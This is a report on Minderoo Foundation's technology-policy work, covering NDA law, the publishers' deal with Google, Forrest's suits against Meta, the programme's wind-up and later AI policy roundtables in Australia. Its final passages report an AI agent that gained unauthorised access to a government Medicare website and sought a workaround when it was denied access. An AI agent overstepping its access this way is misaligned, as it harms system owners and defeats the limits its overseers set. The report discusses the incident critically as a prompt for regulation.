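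Minderoo Foundation told readers that technology companies "are no longer able to enforce these agreements". The statute, Senate Bill 331, is more limited than this suggests. It applies to agreements made from 1 January 2022, and Ozoma's agreement with Pinterest was older. Employers can still keep the amount of a settlement secret and protect their trade secrets. California had already restricted secrecy in settlements of sexual harassment claims, and the act extended the restriction to other kinds of harassment and discrimination, such as those based on race.

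The act covers employers in every industry, not only technology companies. Minderoo said it affected over 40 million people, but that is roughly the population of California, including children and retired people, rather than the number of workers the act protects.

Minderoo said only that Frontier Technology "supported" the act, without specifying whether it provided money, staff or public backing, so its contribution is hard to separate from the work of Ozoma and the bill's other sponsors. Minderoo planned to promote similar laws elsewhere and was working with Ozoma on protections for technology workers outside California, since many companies had staff in other countries or working remotely.

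### Shareholder resolutions

Investors can also press a company by putting a resolution to a vote at its annual meeting. Such votes are usually advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority, though it may find that embarrassing. Minderoo announced in 2021 that it would support resolutions to make technology companies more accountable. A year later it called this work "successful" and said it had supported many technology workers.

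Minderoo did not give the companies' names, the resolutions' demands or the voting results in either annual report. "Successful" could mean that a resolution won a majority or that a company made a concession to avoid a vote. The reference to workers suggests that at least some resolutions were about employment conditions, which would fit the campaign on non-disclosure agreements. Without the voting results and the companies' responses, Minderoo's description is not enough to count the resolutions as an achievement.

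### Small publishers and Google

McDonald's main project was to win money from Google and Facebook for small Australian news publishers. In February 2021 Australia had passed the News Media Bargaining Code, a law meant to make large platforms pay for news. The code applies only to platforms that the government "designates", and a designated platform that cannot agree terms with a publisher faces arbitration. The government designated no platforms, but it kept designation as a threat while Google and Facebook made private deals with News Corp, Nine and other large publishers. Small publishers had little bargaining power with the two companies.

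Competitors who bargain as a group risk breaking competition law. From June 2021 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's competition regulator, let businesses with an annual turnover below A$10 million form a group and gain legal protection automatically by filing a one-page notice. The ACCC's *Collective bargaining class exemption* lists four notices from Minderoo, two for an original group of publishers and two for an expanded group. In each pair, one notice covers bargaining with Google's parent company Alphabet and the other covers bargaining with Facebook's parent Meta.

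The notices confirm that Minderoo represented the publishers, but the ACCC does not assess the merits of a group's demands before protection starts. The exemption also does not require the other party to negotiate.

The group began in November 2021 as the Public Interest Publishers Alliance, with 18 members, including The Greek Herald, the Australian Jewish News and Renew Economy. Hal Crawford, a media analyst and critic of the code, told Turvill that bargaining together would strengthen the publishers' position but still leave it "quite weak", because politicians respond to publishers with large audiences. He thought they could hope at best for a group settlement without much money for any one member.

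At the end of May 2022, after six months of negotiation, Google agreed to pay 24 publishers in a group settlement. Meta did not make a deal with them. The terms of Google's deal are secret, and the publishers had to sign non-disclosure agreements. These were ordinary commercial agreements, unlike the ones Ozoma opposed, but they prevent outsiders from checking how good the deal was. Fiona Fox of Australian Rural and Regional News said it "could make a world of difference" to her business (Turvill, 2022, *Support for Australia’s News Media Bargaining Code grows as 24 publishing minnows*).

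The publishers disagreed about why they had succeeded. Nelson Yap of the Australian Property Journal credited Minderoo and Andrew Forrest, and had little hope for small publishers outside the group. Lawrence Gibbons, who published the Star Observer and City Hub, said the publishers would have received nothing without the code. Fox thought the threat of designation might have pushed Google to negotiate.

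Gibbons and Yap could both be right. The code gave Google a reason to settle, and Minderoo gave small newsrooms a well-known backer and a negotiator they could hardly have afforded. But not every deal of this kind needed Minderoo. Gibbons had already secured his own agreement with Google when the alliance formed, and Country Press Australia had used the same competition rules to win a deal for 70 titles. Frontier Technology's role is still clearer here than in any of its other campaigns, because Minderoo filed the notices and McDonald led the talks.

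The deal was supposed to run for five years, until 2027, but in 2025 Google told the publishers that it would end their individual agreements. The Greek Herald's *Independent and ethnic media in Australia face uncertainty after Google cuts funding* described the arrangement as ending "two years early". Muscat (2025) reported in *Google changes deal with small Australian publishers* that Google wanted a third party to run the scheme and gave the publishers' complaints about paperwork as its reason. Insiders described Google's letter as a "notice of non-renewal", which suggests that the five-year deal may have rested on agreements that Google could decline to renew.

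Google kept some of its paid news deals in Australia, and says it renewed more than 50 agreements in 2025, covering over 100 publications. Minderoo's publishers had won their payments through a negotiation that Google entered under threat of designation, and the government had still not designated Google by 2025.

### Whistleblowers, trade and the metaverse

In 2022 Minderoo Foundation planned to focus next on protecting whistleblowers and on a grassroots education campaign. It reasoned that a single whistleblower can have an outsized effect on the technology industry, and Haugen was a recent example. It also wanted stronger digital protections in trade agreements and continued support for small publishers abroad. In December 2022 McDonald spoke about paying for news at the first in a series of Minderoo webinars, alongside representatives of the technology industry and American publishers,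 according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Minderoo Webinar 1* (2023).

The most unusual plan was the XR30 Knowledge Fund, which was to study how the "metaverse", a proposed internet of shared virtual worlds, might affect health and wellbeing, particularly for women and children. "XR" commonly stands for extended reality, a general term for virtual and augmented reality. The subject was topical because Facebook had renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to signal its commitment to the metaverse.

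Minderoo did not say how much money the fund would have or who would receive it. It is unclear whether the fund made any grants, or how much of the whistleblower campaign went ahead. Both had little time to proceed because Minderoo removed Frontier Technology from its website in 2023.

### Forrest's own cases against Meta

In 2022, while Frontier Technology was campaigning, Andrew Forrest brought two court cases against Facebook in his own name over fraudulent cryptocurrency advertisements. In Australia he used laws that let a private person prosecute a foreign company for a crime if public prosecutors consent. Prosecutors declined to pursue the charges in April 2024 (Stempel, 2024, *Meta Must Face Australian Billionaire Forrest’s U.S. Lawsuit Over Scam Facebook Crypto*).

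The other case, a civil suit in California, has gone much better for Forrest. Meta's main defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that protects internet companies from liability for material that other people post, but not for material that the companies help to create. Forrest argues that Meta's advertising tools, including its AI features, helped to make the fraudsters' advertisements as well as deliver them.

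On 17 June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts allowed the suit to continue. He found a factual dispute over whether the tools were neutral or had contributed to the advertisements' content. Forrest could therefore try to prove that Meta had been negligent and had misused his name and image. He called the suit the first US civil case in which a social media company had failed to invoke Section 230 over its advertising business.

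Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* describes two later rulings that show how far the argument may reach. Judge Seeborg rejected the theory that a platform develops an advertisement's content merely by showing it to more people. On the same day, he let another case against Meta continue because its plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had produced the final content of fraudulent advertisements. On this reasoning, the argument depends on whether the company's software changes the advertisement.

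Records of each advertisement's final appearance were therefore central to Forrest's case, and Meta had not kept them all. On 10 August 2026 Pitts found the company grossly negligent, though he did not find that it had intended harm. Meta said it had needed two years to discover that the data existed, an explanation the judge called "simply not credible", according to an AFP report in The Standard.

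He ordered Meta to pay Forrest's fees and costs. The jury must also treat each missing record as a case in which Meta's tools were used, according to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026). The order is a serious setback for Meta, but it does not find the company liable for the frauds. AFP expected Meta to ask Pitts to dismiss the case on immunity grounds at a hearing before the end of 2026.

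The litigation was separate from Frontier Technology, but it bears on the programme's independence. Forrest was co-chair of the foundation, and both he and the programme accused Facebook of failing to control harmful advertising. Evidence that Facebook approved dangerous advertisements for teenagers was useful to anyone trying to show that its checks were poor. Minderoo did not mention his dispute in its 2021 or 2022 account of the programme, and it should have disclosed the dispute when it presented research on Facebook's advertisements.

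This is more a reason for disclosure than for doubting the findings. Williams and colleagues published their method and its limits, and they studied the profiling of teenagers, not fraud. The campaign on non-disclosure agreements and the deal with Google did not obviously help Forrest's cases.

The conflict was sharper in the publishers' talks with Meta. Minderoo was seeking a deal for small businesses that had an interest in a quick settlement, while its co-chair was trying to have Meta convicted of a crime. There is no evidence that this is why Meta refused, and the company had already failed to reach deals with larger outlets that had agreements with Google, such as the broadcaster SBS.

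## How the initiative was wound up and what AI work followed

Minderoo wound up Frontier Technology during a reorganisation of the whole foundation. John Hartman, who also runs the Forrests' private company Tattarang, became Minderoo's chief executive in October 2022. By then the foundation had grown from 85 employees in 2019 to about 350, with several offices abroad. Over the next two years, Hartman cut the staff by about a third, and AI went from having its own programme to being one of several subjects in a part of the foundation meant for urgent threats.

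### Eleven initiatives become three areas

Minderoo reviewed its strategy in the 2022–23 financial year, after what Hartman (2024) called "a period of rapid growth". It first set out the resulting 2030 strategy in June 2023. Business News, a Western Australian publication, later reported in an admiring profile that the foundation had evaluated its 11 initiatives and was now concentrating on communities, gender equality and natural ecosystems. The foundation also kept Impact Missions, its arm for emerging issues and existential threats.

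According to BRW's *Forrests give $150m to gender equality fund* (2024), the Forrests accepted that they may have taken on "too many causes in too many jurisdictions" and wanted more emphasis on Australia and the Asia Pacific. They were not short of money, since in the same financial year they gave the foundation Fortescue shares worth A$4.9 billion, which raised its endowment from about A$2.6 billion to A$7.6 billion.

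The job cuts came in April 2024. Thompson reported in *Forrests’ $10b philanthropic foundation to cut 100 jobs* that about 100 employees would leave or move to other roles. Some were to go to the Forrest family's companies, so fewer than 100 people may have lost their jobs. Business News reported that Minderoo also planned to consolidate its international offices and raise the share of its resources reaching beneficiaries from 50–60 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

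Later that year the Forrests stepped down as co-chairs. Their replacement, Allan Myers, had already been on the board for 14 years. Grogan reported in *Barrister and businessman Allan Myers to replace Forrests as chair of Minderoo* that the Forrests would remain directors.

### The end of Frontier Technology

Minderoo took down the programme's web page in 2023 and does not appear to have publicly explained why it ended Frontier Technology in particular. Neither Business News nor Grogan mentioned the programme when they covered the restructuring.

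The general reasons fit Frontier Technology fairly well, since technology belongs to none of the three new areas and four of the five university centres were outside Australia. But after the same review, Walk Free continued under gender equality and Thrive by Five under communities, so Minderoo could presumably have found a place for Frontier Technology too if it had wanted to keep the name and the team.

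Minderoo kept the programme's director, Emma McDonald, for a while. An undated profile by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy lists her as acting executive director of Impact Missions, a post she probably took after the new strategy appeared in 2023. Cropp reported that she left in 2024 to work as a lawyer at Seven West Media, an Australian media company. It is unclear whether she left before or after the April cuts.

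AI was not prominent in Impact Missions at first. In his review of 2024, Hartman described its work as humanitarian aid to the Middle East, worth more than A$43 million, and a campaign for a global treaty on plastics. He did not mention AI, although Minderoo had held an AI summit that August and was helping to fund work on a national AI standard.

### Spending after the restructuring

Minderoo shifted spending from its own staff to outside organisations. The figures below combine several lines from the foundation's *Financial Report 2023/2024* and *Financial Report 2024/2025*.

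| A$ million | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grants and donations | 154.3 | 137.7 | 258.7 |
| Wages, project and corporate staff | 44.1 | 43.6 | 33.3 |
| All spending | 268.8 | 244.5 | 355.4 |
| Grants and donations as a share of all spending | 57% | 56% | 73% |

Minderoo met its target in the first full year after the cuts, if grants and donations are a fair measure of what reaches beneficiaries. The board then approved a budget of more than A$400 million for 2025–26, the foundation's largest to date.

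In 2021 Minderoo broke down its costs by initiative, but the accounts in these two reports sort them by type, such as grants, wages and contractors. They therefore do not show what Frontier Technology cost in its last year, or how much of the money for Impact Missions now goes to AI. The foundation as a whole spent far more in 2024–25 than it did when Frontier Technology existed, so the end of the programme does not by itself mean that Minderoo spends less on AI.

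### American and Chinese experts on military AI

One project, a US–China dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, outlasted Frontier Technology. Minderoo has supported it since 2019. It is a Track II dialogue, in which experts from rival states meet unofficially. The experts cannot make binding agreements, but they can test ideas that a diplomat could not raise without seeming to commit a government, and then take the useful ones back to officials.

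Minderoo Foundation considers agreement on terms for the use of AI in national security a key outcome. The result is modest but useful, because two governments can both promise "human control" of a weapon when one means that a person approves each strike and the other means that a person can switch the system off.

Minderoo then writes that this work "was followed by a historic agreement" between the two countries to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did affirm that principle when they met in Lima in November 2024, but it was a political statement, not a treaty with inspections or penalties.

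Minderoo claims only that the agreement came after the dialogue, but readers will take it to mean that the dialogue helped bring the agreement about. That is possible, since the experts had been discussing military AI for five years by then. The agreement could also have come about more directly. The United States had committed itself to human control of nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and officials from the two governments held their own talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Testimony from an official or a participant that the negotiators had drawn on the dialogue would support crediting it, but Minderoo offers none.

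Minderoo has stayed involved with China. According to its *8 things to know about artificial intelligence*, Minderoo and Tsinghua brought together officials, scientists and industry leaders from the United States, China and elsewhere during the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to discuss cooperation on risks from the most advanced AI. Minderoo also joined the first UN Global Dialogue on AI, in Geneva, and planned to take its work to the UN General Assembly in New York.

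### The summit at Minderoo Station

In mid-August 2024 Minderoo held a multi-day Artificial Intelligence Summit at Minderoo Station, Andrew Forrest's remote property in the Pilbara. More than 30 people from government, universities and technology attended, including Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

Minderoo paid for her travel from Perth and her accommodation, and she did not declare either. Australian officials must disclose gifts or hospitality worth more than A$100. Cropp, who first reported this that December, found only one entry in the official's register for the quarter, a Sydney conference on 2 September worth A$2,200. Her office evidently knew how to declare such events, because it declared that conference, which was held about two weeks after the trip Minderoo paid for.

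Inman Grant's office replied that transport and lodging at the site were "only available from the organisers", that she had not signed a non-disclosure agreement and that she would now declare the trip. The lack of alternatives explains why she accepted the hospitality but not why she left it off the register. Minderoo did not respond to Cropp.

The omission mattered more than the sum because of who the host was. Forrest, who Cropp believed was at the summit, was suing Meta, and Inman Grant regulates Meta's platforms. There is no evidence that the visit affected any of her decisions. But Minderoo had set up Frontier Technology to demand openness from powerful companies, and it weakened that cause by entertaining a regulator in private.

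### Work with universities, British partners and Signal

Minderoo does much of its newer AI work in Australia through the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. In 2023 it became the major funder of the institute's programme to help company directors govern AI responsibly. In 2024 it supported the institute's part in developing Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard. In 2025 the two organisations began work on laws for high-risk AI and on regulators' capacity to enforce them.

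The voluntary standard is an odd project for a foundation that dismissed voluntary ethics statements in 2019. Minderoo now calls the standard "a step toward enforceable national regulation", but the companies and professional bodies it criticised could have defended their statements in roughly the same way. In 2025, however, the government issued more voluntary guidance instead of a comprehensive AI act, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

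Minderoo made two other commitments in 2025. It started AI International Guardrails, a three-year project with British partners to advance regulatory reform in Britain and align it with efforts in Australia. It also supported the Signal Foundation, the organisation behind the encrypted messaging service, as a defence against surveillance and censorship. Of all the current projects, the Signal grant is closest in spirit to Frontier Technology. Minderoo's published timeline does not give amounts for any of them or name the British partners.

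### What Australians told Minderoo

Minderoo set up SafeAI in late 2025 to bring evidence, experts and campaigners into Australian AI policy. Its evidence comes largely from opinion surveys. Minderoo ran the first in August 2025. For the second, it questioned 2,010 adults between 20 and 28 January 2026, using quotas for age, gender and region, and weighted the answers to match the population.

Almost two-thirds of the respondents thought AI was moving too fast. Their main worries were job losses, privacy breaches and criminal misuse. Only 9 per cent had heard of the government's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. The most popular policy was a balance between safety and innovation, but when Minderoo offered only minimal or strict rules, 69 per cent chose strict ones.

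The last figure shows which of two extremes people disliked less once the researchers had removed the most popular answer. It is good evidence that few Australians want AI left alone, but it doesn't reliably show that 69 per cent want strict regulation.

Minderoo has also reported another result imprecisely. Calabrese (2026) wrote in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits. Minderoo later put the figure at 46 per cent, apparently from the same survey. That may be the largest group, but it is not a majority. Calabrese directs communications and campaigns at Minderoo, a role that includes using the findings to persuade people.

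### The Canberra roundtable

On 14 May 2026 SafeAI held a roundtable at Parliament House in Canberra. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles, industry minister Tim Ayres and assistant minister for technology Andrew Charlton attended. Minderoo Foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* (2026) lists 26 people, including academics, civil servants, consultants and an adviser from a data centre company. Nick Davis, a co-director of the UTS institute that Minderoo funds, facilitated the discussion.

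Minderoo drew seven priority areas from the discussion. It describes them as matters participants raised, so they are not recommendations that everyone present endorsed.

| Priority area | What participants discussed |
|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Letting people sue large platforms, including chatbot services, that breach their duties |
| Privacy Act reform | A right to have data erased, protection from fully automated decisions, and a test of whether data use is fair and reasonable |
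| AI Safety Institute | More money, powers of enforcement and clear accountability |
| Rules on model training | A fair share for creators and certainty for investors |
| Data centres and computing | Attracting investment with renewable energy and reserving capacity for Australians |
| Testing and evaluation | Checking models against Australian laws and values before release, and selling the service abroad |
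| Indo-Pacific leadership | Common safety standards and support for an international AI treaty |

The first two areas would have fitted easily into Frontier Technology. In 2019 Minderoo wanted companies to be legally accountable for what their systems did, and it objected to permissions that users click through without real choice. A right to sue and a fairness test for data are specific versions of those demands and much more useful to legislators.

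The reason for regulating has changed. In 2019 Minderoo presented rules as a check on companies with too much power. At the roundtable the main argument was that safeguards create trust, and that people who trust AI will use it, which raises productivity and attracts investment. Minderoo titled its report "Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption." This argument is easier to put to an industry minister, but it is weaker because it gives a government no reason to protect people from a harmful product they already trust.

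The AI work that followed has largely left out workers. Supporting their organisations was one of Frontier Technology's three aims in 2020, and job losses were among the top concerns in Minderoo's own survey. Yet none of the seven areas deals with people who lose work to AI, and the list of attendees includes no trade union.

The area on data centres also raises the problem of vested interests again. In June 2025 Minderoo held Fortescue shares worth A$3.7 billion, which had provided about three-quarters of its investment income that year. Fortescue has an energy business that could gain from a policy of using renewable power to attract data centres to Australia. There is no sign that this influenced the discussion, but Minderoo did not mention the shareholding in its report on the roundtable.

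At the same time, Minderoo's language about danger has become stronger. Two of the four staff members it sent to the roundtable work on "Existential Threats", including Tim Rutherford, who heads that work. But its practical proposals are still mostly about rights, liability and corporate power, as they were in 2019.

### The government's plans of July and November 2026

The Australian government had previously intended to rely on existing law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* assigned the new AI Safety Institute to monitor and test AI, while existing regulators dealt with harms in their own fields. In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, with legislation due in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called this a "significant policy pivot".

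Several of the July measures resemble the roundtable's priorities. Large data centres would have to meet energy and water requirements. In the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*, the government promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. On 20 July it published a list of safety priorities, which include a digital duty of care and a second round of privacy reform, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

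As Minderoo wrote, many of the roundtable's themes "were later reflected" in Albanese's speech, but this is weak evidence that the roundtable influenced it. The government had backed a digital duty of care before the roundtable met, as Minderoo acknowledged in its report, and copyright was not on the agenda until participants raised it. Ministers and civil servants also attended, so ideas could have passed from the government to Minderoo's report as easily as the other way.

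The November proposals had a different cause. On 18 June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to a website of Medicare statistics. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. On 10 November Albanese announced a safety regulator and binding standards for companies that offer the most advanced models in Australia, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (Associated Press, 2026). Companies would have to maintain security throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks and report incidents quickly. Those that failed would face fines, which the government had not yet set.

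White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that outside evaluators would have to test the models and that the regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute. At the May roundtable, participants had wanted similar measures, including more testing and an institute with enforcement powers. Mandatory incident reporting, the most direct response to the breach, was not among the seven areas. The breach happened five weeks after the roundtable, so Minderoo can hardly claim the November plan as its own result.

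Minderoo had summed up the May roundtable in the phrase "leverage creates agency". Marles, who had attended the roundtable, spoke at the November press conference of the need to "maximize our agency". He may have picked up the word in May, but it is also an ordinary word for a defence minister to use about a technology that his country mostly imports.

Some critics of the November plan asked for things that Minderoo had wanted in 2019. Geoff Webb, in comments that Monash University released and The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) reproduced, welcomed the measures but called on the government to make clear that those who create and deploy AI systems are legally responsible for what the systems do. Frontier Technology had called for designers and company directors to be held legally responsible in the same way.

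His colleague Chetan Arora argued that the agent in the Medicare case had a vague goal and "no hard stop condition", so it looked for a workaround when the website denied it access. He wanted a written limit on what each agent may do unsupervised, and a rule that the agent must stop and report when it meets a barrier. Such a rule goes further than the off-switch Minderoo called for in 2019, because the agent would stop without anyone having to notice the problem first.
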